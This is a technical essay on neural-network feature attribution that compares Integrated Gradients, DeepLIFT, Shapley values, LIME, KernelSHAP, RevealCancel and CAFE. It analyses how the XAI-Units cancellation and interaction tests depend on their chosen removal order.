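Infidelity, the measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed, would not settle which scores are best. If removing a, removing b and removing both are equally likely, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.135, while two zeros and the test's expected scores of 0.9 and −0.9 both have an infidelity of 0.27. The expected scores correctly predict the effect of removing b but wrongly predict that removing a would lower the output by 0.9. Someone who preferred infidelity to the benchmark's expected scores would therefore rank the Shapley values first and the other two equal.

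For some conflicts, a single score per input is not enough. Dejl and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 otherwise:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$$

At a = b = 1 the output is 1, the same as at the baseline. Either input alone would lower it to 0, and adding the other restores it to 1. The gradient-based methods again return 0 for both inputs, but so does an exact Shapley calculation, since each input lowers the output by 1 when it enters first and raises it by 1 when it enters second. Any complete method that treats the two inputs alike must return zeros, because the scores have to be equal and add up to 0. Using a removal order would give 1 and −1, but the function gives no basis for choosing which input gets the minus sign.

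Dejl and colleagues accept that attribution scores often cannot capture every conflict between a model's inputs. Their method, CAFE, gives each input separate positive and negative scores.

### Errors on the hand-built network

Lee and colleagues motivate their cancellation test with a model that predicts a hospital patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the predicted risk, but this reasoning may not hold if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug.

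In the test, each of ten numerical inputs x has a partner c that is 0 or 1. When c = 0, x adds wx to the output, where w is the weight of x, and the expected scores are wx for x and 0 for c. When c = 1, c cancels this contribution, and the expected scores are wx for x and −wx for c. For example, if w = 0.5, x = 2 and c = 1, the expected scores are 1 for x and −1 for c.

These are the mean squared errors, with standard deviations over five trials:

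| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.175 ± 0.040 | 0.108 ± 0.026 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 ± 0.040 | 0.060 ± 0.023 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 ± 0.040 | 0.061 ± 0.023 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 ± 0.013 | 0.068 ± 0.022 |
| LIME with lasso regression | 0.092 ± 0.022 | 0.113 ± 0.030 |
| LIME with ordinary regression | 0.179 ± 0.040 | 0.253 ± 0.059 |
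| KernelSHAP | 0.470 ± 0.116 | 0.574 ± 0.113 |

The three gradient-based methods have identical errors on the hand-built network, probably because the network has no biases. XAI-Units' documentation page for *model.conflicting* lists weights and activation functions for the layers, with an empty entry between them where biases would normally go. In a ReLU network without biases, halving all the inputs halves every unit's summed input, so no unit turns on or off between a zero baseline and the input. The slope at the input, the average slope along the path and DeepLIFT's ratio are then all the same, so the three errors shouldn't count as separate failures.

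The measured error of 0.175 is also about what one would expect. The gradient-based methods are correct for pairs without cancellation and return zero for both inputs of a cancelled pair, which gives a squared error of w²x² for each input. If the experiment used the default settings of XAI-Units, w²x² averages 1/3 and half of the pairs are cancelled, so the expected error is 0.167. The difference between the measured and expected errors is well within the variation between trials.

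Exact Shapley values would have a quarter of the gradient-based methods' error, or about 0.042 with these settings. Shapley value sampling had a measured error of 0.055, so the gradient-based methods' error was about 3.2 times as large, instead of 4 times. Random sampling could explain the difference. In each sampled order, a cancelled pair gets either the test's expected scores or two zeros, depending on which input enters first. Averaging m random orders multiplies the exact calculation's expected error by 1 + 1/m, so the ratio would be 3.2 with four orders and about 3.85 with 25. Most of the measured error therefore comes from the test's choice of removal order, and very little of it could be a fault in the method.

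Lee and colleagues write that perturbation-based methods do not seem affected by zero gradients. This is true of Shapley value sampling, but KernelSHAP had an error of 0.470, about 2.7 times that of the gradient-based methods. With the default settings, a method that returned zero for every input in every case would have an error of only 0.25. LIME with ordinary regression did no better than the gradient-based methods.

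According to the paper, perturbing inputs is also not sufficient, and methods based on a linear fit struggle because the model is non-linear. Non-linearity cannot fully explain why KernelSHAP struggles, because KernelSHAP would return exact Shapley values if it used all 1,048,576 variants of the 20 inputs instead of a small sample.

A noisy fit would also explain why the lasso penalty roughly halves LIME's error here, although it made LIME slightly worse on the weighted sum. The penalty shrinks the coefficients, which should help if many of them are too large by chance.

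### Why the trained network gives smaller errors

On the trained network, the error of Integrated Gradients fell by about two thirds, to 0.060, and DeepLIFT's fell to 0.061, making both about as accurate as Shapley value sampling. Every perturbation-based method had a larger error on the trained network than on the hand-built one.

The increases are easier to explain than the decreases, because the trained network had not learned the rule perfectly. Its predictions had a mean squared error of 0.160, about a tenth of the output's variance with the default settings.

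Lee and colleagues think their hand-built network makes an inherent weakness of gradient-based methods worse. They speculate that training spreads a conflict over several neurons, so fewer gradients are cut off, but they did not test this.

There is another possible explanation, which needs only one neuron. Trained networks normally have biases, and with a bias the heart-attack rule can take a different form:

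$$y = 0.9a - 0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

When a and b are each 0 or 1, this network gives the same outputs as ReLU(0.9a − b). Chest pain always adds 0.9, and the ReLU unit subtracts it if both symptoms are present. On the path to a = b = 1, the unit is off for the first half and on for the second, so the slope for a changes from 0.9 to 0 and the slope for b changes from 0 to −0.9. Integrated Gradients averages these to 0.45 and −0.45, the same as the Shapley values. DeepLIFT returns the same scores, because the unit's output rises from 0 to 1 while its summed input rises from −1 to 1, a ratio of ½. Input times gradient uses only the slopes at the end of the path and returns 0 and −0.9.

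The mean squared errors are 0.2025 for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT and 0.405 for input times gradient, compared with 0.81 for all three on the original unit. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also improved most on the trained network in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and input times gradient improved less. This doesn't prove that the trained networks cancel inputs in this way, but it shows that gradient-based methods can do better even when the conflict isn't spread over several neurons.

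A larger bias moves the scores further. These three networks follow the same rule for zeros and ones, and the table gives the scores of a and b at a = b = 1:

| Network | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | Input times gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(0.9a − b) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.45, −0.45 |
| 0.9a − 0.9 ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0.45, −0.45 | 0, −0.9 | 0.45, −0.45 |
| 0.9a − ReLU(0.9a + 8.1b − 8.1) | 0.81, −0.81 | 0, −8.1 | 0.45, −0.45 |

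On the third network, Integrated Gradients comes much closer to the test's expected scores than exact Shapley values do, while input times gradient gives b a score nine times too large. The networks differ only for input values between 0 and 1. At a = b = 0.5, the first outputs 0 and the other two output 0.45. Integrated Gradients depends on these intermediate outputs, but the medical rule does not determine them because a symptom is either present or absent. Whoever builds the test network chooses these outputs, and that choice determines the error of Integrated Gradients.

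## Methods designed to show cancelled effects

Gradient-based methods use only the sum of a ReLU unit's inputs, so they miss an effect that another input has cancelled inside the unit. Two methods, RevealCancel and CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations), treat positive and negative inputs separately. RevealCancel is the second DeepLIFT rule of 2017. Dejl and colleagues introduced CAFE together with their definition of a conflict.

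### RevealCancel

Shrikumar and colleagues explain RevealCancel with min(a, b), which a network can calculate as a − ReLU(a − b). If a = 10 and b = 6, with a zero baseline, the ReLU's input is 4, so it is on and the Rescale ratio is 1. Through the ReLU, a contributes −10 to the output and b contributes 6. Since a also adds 10 directly, Rescale gives 0 to a and 6 to b. This hides that b would have contributed nothing if a had been 0.

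RevealCancel splits the change in the unit's summed input into a positive part Δz⁺ and a negative part Δz⁻, here 10 and −6. It measures the effect of each part with the other part absent and again with it present, and takes the average. With σ for the ReLU and z⁰ for the summed input at the baseline,

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(z^0+\Delta z^+)-\sigma(z^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(z^0+\Delta z^-+\Delta z^+)-\sigma(z^0+\Delta z^-)\big]$$

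$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(z^0+\Delta z^-)-\sigma(z^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(z^0+\Delta z^++\Delta z^-)-\sigma(z^0+\Delta z^+)\big]$$

In the example, Δy⁺ is ½(10) + ½(4) = 7 and Δy⁻ is ½(0) + ½(4 − 10) = −3. The network subtracts the unit's output, so a gets 10 − 7 = 3 and b gets 3. These are also the Shapley values.

With more inputs, RevealCancel only approximates the Shapley values, because it divides each part's effect among the inputs in that part in proportion to their contributions. Suppose y = ReLU(a − b − d), where a is chest pain, b and d are symptoms that can each cancel it, and all three inputs equal 1. Chest pain raises the output only if it is added before both b and d, so its Shapley value is ⅓. RevealCancel treats b and d as one part and gives chest pain ½. Neither method gives chest pain the 1 that it would add if b and d were absent.

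Showing more cancelled effects isn't always an improvement. Shrikumar and colleagues note that a unit may be off because its inputs are only noise, in which case Rescale's zeros are preferable. They trained a network on simulated DNA, and one of its tasks was to recognise sequences containing binding patterns for both of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and Rescale occasionally missed the relevance of the TAL1 pattern. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in the convolutional layers as well made the scores noisier. The researchers think the convolutional layers detect patterns, and that their units stay off when no pattern is present.

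In a test on images of handwritten digits, the task was to turn one digit into another by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image. RevealCancel chose the pixels better than the other methods that work backwards through the network, and it did better than Rescale in every layer where the two were compared.

### A formal definition of conflict

Dejl and colleagues define conflicts between sets of features, of which the two heart-attack symptoms are the simplest case. Write f(x∖C) for the output when all features in the set C have their baseline values. Then C counteracts another set C′ if

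$$\frac{f(x) - f(x\setminus C)}{f(x\setminus C) - f(x\setminus (C\cup C'))} < 0$$

Two sets are in conflict if either counteracts the other. The definition uses sets because in cases like ReLU(a − b − d), removing b alone has no effect while d still cancels a, so only b and d together counteract a. A conflict is minimal if no smaller sets would be in conflict.

The magnitude of the counteraction is again the smaller of the two changes,

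$$M(C, C') = \min\big(|f(x) - f(x\setminus C)|,\; |f(x\setminus C) - f(x\setminus(C\cup C'))|\big)$$

if C counteracts C′, and 0 otherwise. The conflict magnitude is the larger of M(C, C′) and M(C′, C). In the three-symptom example, removing b and d raises the output from 0 to 1, and removing a then lowers it to 0, so the magnitude is 1.

This definition also includes conflicts without any interaction. In y = 2a − 3b, a and b conflict whenever both are positive, because a raises the output and b lowers it. Attribution methods have no difficulty with such conflicts.

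One score per feature often cannot capture every conflict between inputs, so Dejl and colleagues set a weaker requirement. They call a method locally conflict-aware if it never omits or understates a minimal conflict within a single unit. RevealCancel fails this requirement on the heart-attack unit, ReLU(0.9a − b), because it gives chest pain a score of 0.45 when the conflict has a magnitude of 0.9.

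Local conflict awareness sets only a minimum size for the scores. A method that ignored the ReLU and returned 0.9 and −1 would satisfy it, as would one that returned 90 and −100. Completeness rules out both, because it requires the scores in this example to add up to 0. Dejl and colleagues prove that CAFE is complete at every setting, and that at its highest setting it is also locally conflict-aware on ReLU multilayer perceptrons with a zero baseline.

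### How CAFE calculates its scores

CAFE carries two totals forward through the network, one for positive and one for negative contributions. At the input layer, a feature above its baseline value has a positive score equal to the difference, and a feature below it has a negative score. CAFE stores both as sizes without a sign. At a linear layer, it calculates

$$P = W^{+}s^{+} + W^{-}s^{-} + b^{+}, \qquad N = W^{-}s^{+} + W^{+}s^{-} + b^{-}$$

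where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores so far, W⁺ and b⁺ contain the positive weights and biases, and W⁻ and b⁻ contain the sizes of the negative ones. A negative score times a negative weight therefore counts as positive. Biases enter as contributors of their own.

At an activation function, CAFE calculates how much of P and N passes through, in two versions. The linear score flows follow a ratio like Rescale's and normally leave out cancelled effects. The peak score flows add what the positive or negative inputs would have done without the other side. The general formulas are long because they have to cover functions that fall in some places and rise in others, but for a ReLU unit with a zero baseline they reduce to this:

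| Unit | Linear flows (positive, negative) | Peak flows (positive, negative) |
|---|---|---|
| On (P > N) | P, N | P, N |
| Off (P ≤ N) | 0, 0 | P, P |

In every cell, the positive flow minus the negative flow is the unit's actual output, which keeps the scores complete. The user chooses a conflict constant c between 0 and 1, and CAFE uses

$$\text{flow} = (1-c)\cdot\text{linear flow} + c\cdot\text{peak flow}$$

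The forward pass ends with one positive and one negative total for the output. In the backward pass, CAFE differentiates each total with respect to the inputs, treating the ratios at the activation functions as constants, and multiplies each derivative by the input's distance from the baseline. This gives every input a positive and a negative score. The difference between them is a combined score comparable with other methods' scores.

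For the heart-attack unit at a = b = 1, P is 0.9 and N is 1, so the unit is off. The linear flows are 0 and the peak flows are both 0.9. With c = 1, a gets 0.9 and b gets −0.9, and with c = 0.5 they get 0.45 and −0.45. The scores for c = 0.5 equal the Shapley values and the RevealCancel scores here, but only because the unit is off. When b is 0.5, the unit is on and c has no effect:

| Method | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
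|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.9, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| RevealCancel, Shapley values | 0.65, −0.25 | 0.45, −0.45 |
| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 0.9, −0.5 | 0.45, −0.45 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 0.9, −0.5 | 0.9, −0.9 |

In both columns, the last row matches the expected scores from removing b first. At c = 1, CAFE in effect removes the negative inputs of each ReLU unit before the positive ones, so the cancellation test's removal order is built into the method.

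CAFE also limits each linear flow to the size of the peak flow. This matters for functions such as GELU, which is similar to ReLU but smooth, and dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Dejl and colleagues give the example GELU(50a − 51b), where both inputs rise from a baseline of 1 to 2. The output rises by only 0.11, but Integrated Gradients assigns −5.66 to a and 5.77 to b. CAFE with c = 0 assigns −0.05 to a and 0.16 to b.

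Separate positive and negative scores are useful where a single score has to be zero, as in the network that outputs 1 if two binary inputs are equal. At a = b = 1, RevealCancel returns 0 for both inputs, like the gradient-based methods. CAFE with c = 1 gives each input a positive score of 1 and a negative score of 1, and gives the bias a positive score of 1. The combined scores of the inputs are still 0, so a user has to look at the separate scores to see the cancelled effects.

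### The same behaviour on other networks

CAFE recovers a cancelled effect when the cancelling input has switched a unit off. A network can also cancel an input by switching on a unit that subtracts its effect, as 0.9a − 0.9 ReLU(a + b − 1) does. This network follows the same heart-attack rule for zeros and ones, but CAFE's combined scores are quite different at a = b = 1:

| Method | ReLU(0.9a − b) | 0.9a − 0.9 ReLU(a + b − 1) |
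|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0, 0 | 0.45, −0.45 |
| RevealCancel | 0.45, −0.45 | 0.45, −0.45 |
| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 0.45, −0.45 | 0, −0.9 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 0.9, −0.9 | 0, −0.9 |

On the second network, CAFE gives the remaining 0.9 to the bias. Chest pain has a positive score of 0.9 from its direct connection and a negative score of 0.9 from the ReLU unit, so its combined score is 0 for any c. CAFE's mean squared error against the expected scores is then 0.405, twice that of Integrated Gradients.

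The problem is clearer with the minimum of two inputs, a and b. At a = 10 and b = 6, CAFE with c = 1 attributes 0 to a and 6 to b on the network a − ReLU(a − b). On b − ReLU(b − a), which calculates the same minimum, it attributes 6 to a and 0 to b. RevealCancel attributes 3 to each input on both networks.

Dejl and colleagues accept that CAFE's scores depend on the wiring. They argue that a method for finding conflicts should show effects inside the network even if they do not change the output. This is a good argument for someone debugging the network, but a user who wants to know which input determined the minimum gets opposite answers from equivalent models. CAFE can also report impossible effects. Dejl and colleagues give the example of ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)), which is 0 for every x. At x = 1, CAFE with c = 1 gives x a score of 1 and the bias a score of −1, because it applies its rules to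 each unit separately.

### Results on synthetic data

Dejl and colleagues tested CAFE on the same kind of input pairs as the cancellation test in XAI-Units, with the same expected scores. They used hand-built networks and trained networks with two hidden layers, and generated five datasets of 10,000 samples for each setting. The chance of cancellation fell from 30% with two pairs to 15% with five, 5% with 100 and 1% with 1,000. The table gives root mean squared errors for some of the ReLU networks:

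| Method | Hand-built, 2 pairs | Hand-built, 5 pairs | Hand-built, 100 pairs | Hand-built, 1,000 pairs | Trained, 2 pairs | Trained, 5 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3.31 | 2.18 | 1.14 | 0.50 | 3.18 | 2.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.81 | 1.53 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 1.81 | 1.53 |
| Shapley value sampling | 1.59 | 1.12 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 1.59 | 1.12 |
| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 1.85 | 1.13 |
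| CAFE, c = 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The zeros in the last row follow from the formulas. The hand-built networks cancel an input by giving its partner a large negative weight that switches a unit off, and for such networks CAFE with c = 1 returns exactly the expected scores. The zeros confirm that the code is correct, but they don't show that CAFE is better for a user who prefers another removal order. Shapley value sampling has about half the error of Integrated Gradients, also because of the removal order.

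The trained networks are a better test because nobody chose their weights by hand. CAFE with c = 1 had errors between 0.35 and 0.52 on the four sets of trained ReLU networks, compared with 1.12 to 1.59 for Shapley value sampling. With GELU, its errors were larger, from 0.60 to 1.01, but still the smallest of any method. Since CAFE does badly when a network cancels an input by subtraction, the trained networks probably cancelled inputs mostly by switching units off.

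Training lowered the mean squared error of Integrated Gradients by about two thirds in XAI-Units, but by only about 8% in Dejl and colleagues' networks with two pairs. This makes it harder to explain the smaller errors of gradient-based methods on the trained network in XAI-Units as a general effect of training. Dejl and colleagues' networks had learned the rule much more accurately, so part of the improvement in XAI-Units may have occurred because its network had not fully learned the cancellation.

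KernelSHAP did much better than Integrated Gradients with up to ten inputs, but much worse with 200 or 2,000. This supports the earlier suspicion that it does poorly with many inputs because it samples too few variants.

Dejl and colleagues left RevealCancel out of these experiments because, they say, the only available implementation was for the first version of TensorFlow, which did not work with their other software. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes a package for the programming language R, also documents the rule. RevealCancel's formula implies that it would have about half the error of Integrated Gradients on the hand-built networks, as CAFE does with c = 0.5.

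The team that designed CAFE also designed this test and shares three authors with XAI-Units, so neither test is independent support for CAFE.

### Results on real data

For real data there are no expected scores, so Dejl and colleagues mainly used infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict changes in the output. They added random noise to continuous features and occasionally replaced categorical ones, and did this for seven tabular datasets. These are the results for multilayer perceptrons with the smaller of two noise levels (lower is better):

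| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value sampling | CAFE, c = 0 | CAFE, c = 0.5 | CAFE, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 12.01 | 11.92 | 12.85 | 11.94 | 12.06 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 13.81 | 12.39 | 14.52 | 11.89 | 12.13 |
| Adult (income) | 27.578 | 27.598 | 27.554 | 27.549 | 27.552 |
| German Credit | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Titanic (survival) | 4.82 | 5.17 | 4.93 | 4.82 | 5.26 |
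| MIMIC-IV (hospital patients) | 2.25 | 2.22 | 2.33 | 2.16 | 2.50 |
| Covertype (forests) | 618.00 | 577.80 | 616.77 | 605.52 | 617.01 |

CAFE with c = 0.5 was at least as good as Integrated Gradients on every dataset, but the difference was large only on HELOC (14%) and was 4% or less on the others. Shapley value sampling did better than CAFE on COMPAS and Covertype. CAFE has a clearer advantage in speed. On the HELOC networks it took 0.06 seconds, compared with 2.06 seconds for Shapley value sampling and 50 seconds for KernelSHAP.

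CAFE does better with c = 0.5 than with c = 1 here, although c = 1 was far better on the synthetic data. One possible reason, given by Dejl and colleagues, is that conflicts between real features are more complex, which would make the scores that capture them noisier. But a middle value would do better on infidelity even if the scores were no noisier. Adding their smaller noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, to both inputs of the heart-attack unit turns the unit on in about 44% of cases. The scores that best predict the output are then about 0.40 and −0.44. CAFE's scores with c = 0.5 are close to these, and those with c = 1 are about twice as large.

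The difference in size would not matter for this unit alone, because Dejl and colleagues used a version of infidelity that ignores the overall scale of the scores. In a larger network, however, the oversized scores of cancelled inputs are out of proportion to all the others. The more strongly an input is cancelled, the less often noise restores its effect, but the score with c = 1 always includes the full effect.

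The team also tested FT-Transformers, which are transformers for tabular data. CAFE with c = 0.5 did better than the other fast methods on five of the seven datasets, and Dejl and colleagues tentatively attribute this to its handling of conflicts. For the transformers, their results with c = 0 are evidence against this explanation. That setting leaves out most cancelled effects, yet with the smaller noise it was as good as c = 0.5 or better on five datasets. Something else in the method probably helps, perhaps the limit on linear flows or the way it treats attention patterns as fixed weights.

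On maximum sensitivity, which measures how much the scores change between similar inputs, c = 1 had the best or joint best result for all seven sets of multilayer perceptrons. On HELOC, its maximum sensitivity was 0.059, compared with 0.112 for Integrated Gradients. This is consistent with the heart-attack unit, where the gradient-based scores suddenly drop to zero as b passes 0.9, while CAFE's do not change.

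Dejl and colleagues also tried using conflicts to detect unfamiliar data. CAFE's conflict score is the smaller of the inputs' total positive score and total negative score. They trained networks on two features that always agreed. The conflict score rose when the features disagreed and fell when one was missing. They call this part of their work largely exploratory.

### How common are conflicts?

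How much this matters in practice depends on how often trained networks cancel inputs. Dejl and colleagues estimate that an average of 49% of neurons in their multilayer perceptrons and 30% in their FT-Transformers are involved in a conflict. For the multilayer perceptrons, the share ranged from 31% on MIMIC-IV to 80% on HELOC.

These figures are counts of inactive neurons with non-zero inputs, a much looser criterion than the formal definition. For example, the network ReLU(2a + 3b) − ReLU(−2a − 3b) computes the weighted sum 2a + 3b. At a = 1, b = 2, its second unit is inactive because both inputs push it below zero, so neither cancels the other. The looser criterion would still classify 50% of this network's neurons as in conflict.

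In a wide layer, an inactive unit will usually have at least one positive contribution, so most of the counted neurons probably meet the formal definition. But this is weak evidence that the conflicts matter. A ReLU network with random weights drawn symmetrically around zero has about half of its units off before any training, so 49% is roughly the share expected in an untrained network. The count also doesn't measure how large the cancelled effect is or how strongly the neuron affects the output.

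The share of inactive neurons may not measure important conflicts, because CAFE's improvement over gradient-based methods does not consistently rise with it. HELOC has both the highest share and the largest improvement in infidelity, but MIMIC-IV has the lowest share and the second-largest improvement over Integrated Gradients.

One example from the MIMIC-IV network is more convincing than the percentages. Dejl and colleagues extracted a small circuit that predicts whether a patient will die, and applied it to an 89-year-old with a blood oxygen level of 94% and a planned admission. One neuron responds to low oxygen, but the patient's age and planned admission switch it off. This makes medical sense, since older people can have lower normal oxygen levels. Integrated Gradients gives the oxygen level a score of 0, RevealCancel gives it 0.21, and CAFE with c = 1 gives it 0.42. The circuit's output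 is −0.76, so the cancelled effect, as measured by CAFE, is more than half as large as the output.

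## An input that changes another input's weight

Instead of cancelling another input, an input can change how much the other one counts. Lee and colleagues give the example of a credit model in which the importance of a client's salary depends on whether the client is "old" or "young". In their interaction test, a number x has a partner c, a category with the value 0 or 1 that selects the weight of x:

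$$f(x, c) = \begin{cases} w_1 x & \text{if } c = 0 \\ w_2 x & \text{if } c = 1 \end{cases}$$

Let x be the salary and c be 1 for an old client, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3. A salary of 2 then adds 2 points to a young client's credit score and 6 points to an old client's. Without a salary, both get 0 points.

The test removes the number first. For the old client, removing the salary lowers the output from 6 to 0, and changing the age afterwards has no effect. The expected scores are therefore 6 for salary and 0 for age. Methods that only compare these four outputs return something else:

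| Definition or method | Score of x (salary) | Score of c (age) | Sum | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove x first (expected scores) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Remove c first | 2 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| LIME (present or absent, no penalty) | 4 to 6 | 2 to 4 | 6 to 10 | 4 to 8 |
| Feature ablation | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 |

The expected score of 0 for age is hard to defend if someone is checking the model for age discrimination. A young client with the same salary would get 4 points fewer, yet a method passes the test only if it gives age no credit. The 0 is correct in a narrower sense, since age makes no difference for a client without a salary.

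The scores also depend on which age category is coded as 0. If 0 stood for old and 1 for young, the same client would have c = 0, the baseline value, and every method in the table would return 6 for salary and 0 for age. The Shapley value of age would drop from 2 to 0, although the model, the client and the output would be the same.

### The measured errors

Lee and colleagues report these mean squared errors, with standard deviations over five trials:

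| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.124 ± 0.113 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.084 ± 0.070 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.089 ± 0.076 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 ± 0.067 | 0.074 ± 0.067 |
| LIME with lasso regression | 0.090 ± 0.075 | 0.093 ± 0.075 |
| LIME with ordinary regression | 0.099 ± 0.082 | 0.104 ± 0.084 |
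| KernelSHAP | 0.128 ± 0.108 | 0.131 ± 0.105 |

On the hand-built network, the gradient-based methods look perfect and all the perturbation-based methods look flawed. But in the cancellation test, Shapley value sampling had less than a third as much error as the gradient-based methods.

The removal order accounts for the error of Shapley value sampling. When c = 1, the size of the interaction is Δ = (w₂ − w₁)x, and exact Shapley values have an error of Δ²/4 for the pair. When c = 0, they have none. According to the documentation page XAI-Units' *datagenerator.interacting_features*, the default weights lie between −1 and 1 and c is 0 half of the time. If the weights are spread evenly and x has a standard normal distribution, (w₂ − w₁)² averages 2/3 and x² averages 1, so the expected error is

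$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac23 \approx 0.083$$

The measured 0.073 is, if anything, slightly lower, so a correct Shapley calculation would fail this test by about as much as the sampled one did.

This calculation assumes that all ten inputs belong to pairs. By default the package creates only two pairs, which would leave six inputs that don't interact and give an expected error of 0.033. The measured error fits five pairs better. The standard deviations are almost as large as the means, probably because each trial had new weights. A pair with nearly equal weights has hardly any interaction, so a few pairs can determine the result of a trial.

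LIME's scores lie between the Shapley values and the ablation scores, so its expected error with these settings is between 0.083 and 0.167. Ordinary regression had an error of 0.099, near the lower end of that range.

KernelSHAP's larger error probably comes from sampling too few variants, as in the cancellation test. A smaller run of the same test in XAI-Units' *Quickstart*, a walkthrough of the package, supports this. With the default four inputs, which have only 16 variants, KernelSHAP had an error of 0.092 and Shapley value sampling had an error of 0.069. With ten inputs and 1,024 variants, the gap between the two methods' errors was more than twice as large.

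### Two tests of one function

If w₂ = 0, the number x affects the output when c = 0 but not when c = 1, which is the same behaviour as in the cancellation test. The interaction test does not rule this case out. XAI-Units' *model.interaction_features*, the documentation page for the network, mentions that one feature's influence on another can be "either enhanced or canceled".

With w₁ = 1, x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 0, and the two tests have different expected scores for the same function and the same input:

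| Source of the scores | x | c |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction test (remove x first) | 0 | 0 |
| Cancellation test (remove c first) | 2 | −2 |
| Gradient-based methods on a network without biases | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1 | −1 |

The gradient-based methods pass the interaction test and fail the cancellation test, although they return the same two numbers in both. Lee and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the result follows from setting w₂ = 0 in their published definitions. No method can pass both tests here, because it would have to return two different explanations for the same input.

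The same reasoning shows how much the reported ranking depends on the removal order. These are the errors that the formulas imply with the default settings, assuming hand-built networks without biases:

| Test and order | Gradient-based methods | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction, number removed first (the benchmark's choice) | 0 | 0.083 |
| Interaction, category removed first | 0.333 | 0.083 |
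| Cancellation, category removed first (the benchmark's choice) | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| Cancellation, number removed first | 0 | 0.042 |

Changing the order in either test reverses the ranking. The Shapley values have the same error in both orders because they lie halfway between the two sets of expected scores. That makes them a safe choice for someone who does not know which order a test will use, but it is not evidence that they explain the model better.

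The reason for removing the cancelling input first seems to apply to the category in the interaction test too. When a hospital patient has taken a fever-reducing drug, the cancellation test removes the drug first because it makes sense to ask what the temperature would have meant without it. One can just as well ask what the old client's salary would have been worth if the client were young, so it is hard to defend the difference by arguing that the two tests are about different questions.

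### Why the gradient-based methods have no error

The documentation does not give the weights behind the 0.000. It describes linear layers with ReLU units, but two of its pages contradict each other about whether the first or the second feature in a pair changes the other's weight. As with the cancellation network, the model's page suggests that there are no biases.

That is enough to explain the result for a single pair. When c = 1, the output is w₂x for any salary, so its slope with respect to x is w₂. Input times gradient therefore gives x the whole output, w₂x, as its score. Without biases, the three gradient-based methods again agree and their scores add up to the output, so c scores zero. This holds for any weights that make the network follow the rule, and extends to several pairs if each pair has its own units.

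One network of this kind is

$$y = 3x - 2\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 10c)\big]$$

When c = 0, the bracket equals x and the output is 3x − 2x = x. When c = 1, both units are off for any x between −10 and 10, and the output is 3x. The weight has to be large, here 10, so that c can switch off both units for every salary in the data. Lee and colleagues' diagrams have a separate line style for "extreme outlier" weights, so their network may use a similar design.

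Because the network has no biases, halving all inputs halves the output. The old client with a salary of 2 gets 6 points, so a client with a salary of 1 and c = 0.5 must get 3 points. Salary therefore still has a weight of 3 for somebody halfway between young and old. Integrated Gradients moves both inputs along a straight line from zero. Salary has a weight of 3 all along this line and never a weight of 1, so the method gives age no credit.

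### Values between the categories

Like the heart-attack rule, the credit rule leaves the outputs between the categories open. The simplest formula that covers both categories is a product,

$$y = \big(w_1 + (w_2 - w_1)c\big)x = (1 + 2c)x$$

Here the weight rises gradually from 1 to 3. On the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the slope for x is 1 + 2α, which averages 2, and the slope for c is 4α, which also averages 2. Integrated Gradients multiplies these averages by 2 and 1 and returns 4 for salary and 2 for age, the same as the Shapley values. Input times gradient uses the slopes at the end of the path, 3 and 4, and returns 6 and 4, which add up to 10 rather than 6.

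A network with biases can also keep the weight close to 1 until c has almost reached 1:

$$y = x + 2\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 10c - 10) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + 10c - 10)\big]$$

At x = 2, the first unit is on only for the last sixth of the path. All three models give the same outputs at c = 0 and c = 1 for salaries between −10 and 10, but their gradient-based scores for the old client are far apart:

| Model | Output at x = 2, c = 0.5 | Integrated Gradients (x, c) | Input times gradient (x, c) |
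|---|---|---|---|
| Network without biases | 6 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Product (1 + 2c)x | 4 | 4, 2 | 6, 4 |
| Network with biases | 2 | 2.67, 3.33 | 6, 20 |

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients on both networks. As the constant 10 in the last network increases, the Integrated Gradients scores approach 2 and 4, which are the scores from removing the category first. So the choice of outputs for clients who cannot exist moves the Integrated Gradients scores all the way from those of one removal order to those of the other. The method's mean squared error in the interaction test would be 0, 4 or 11.1, depending on which of the three models is used.

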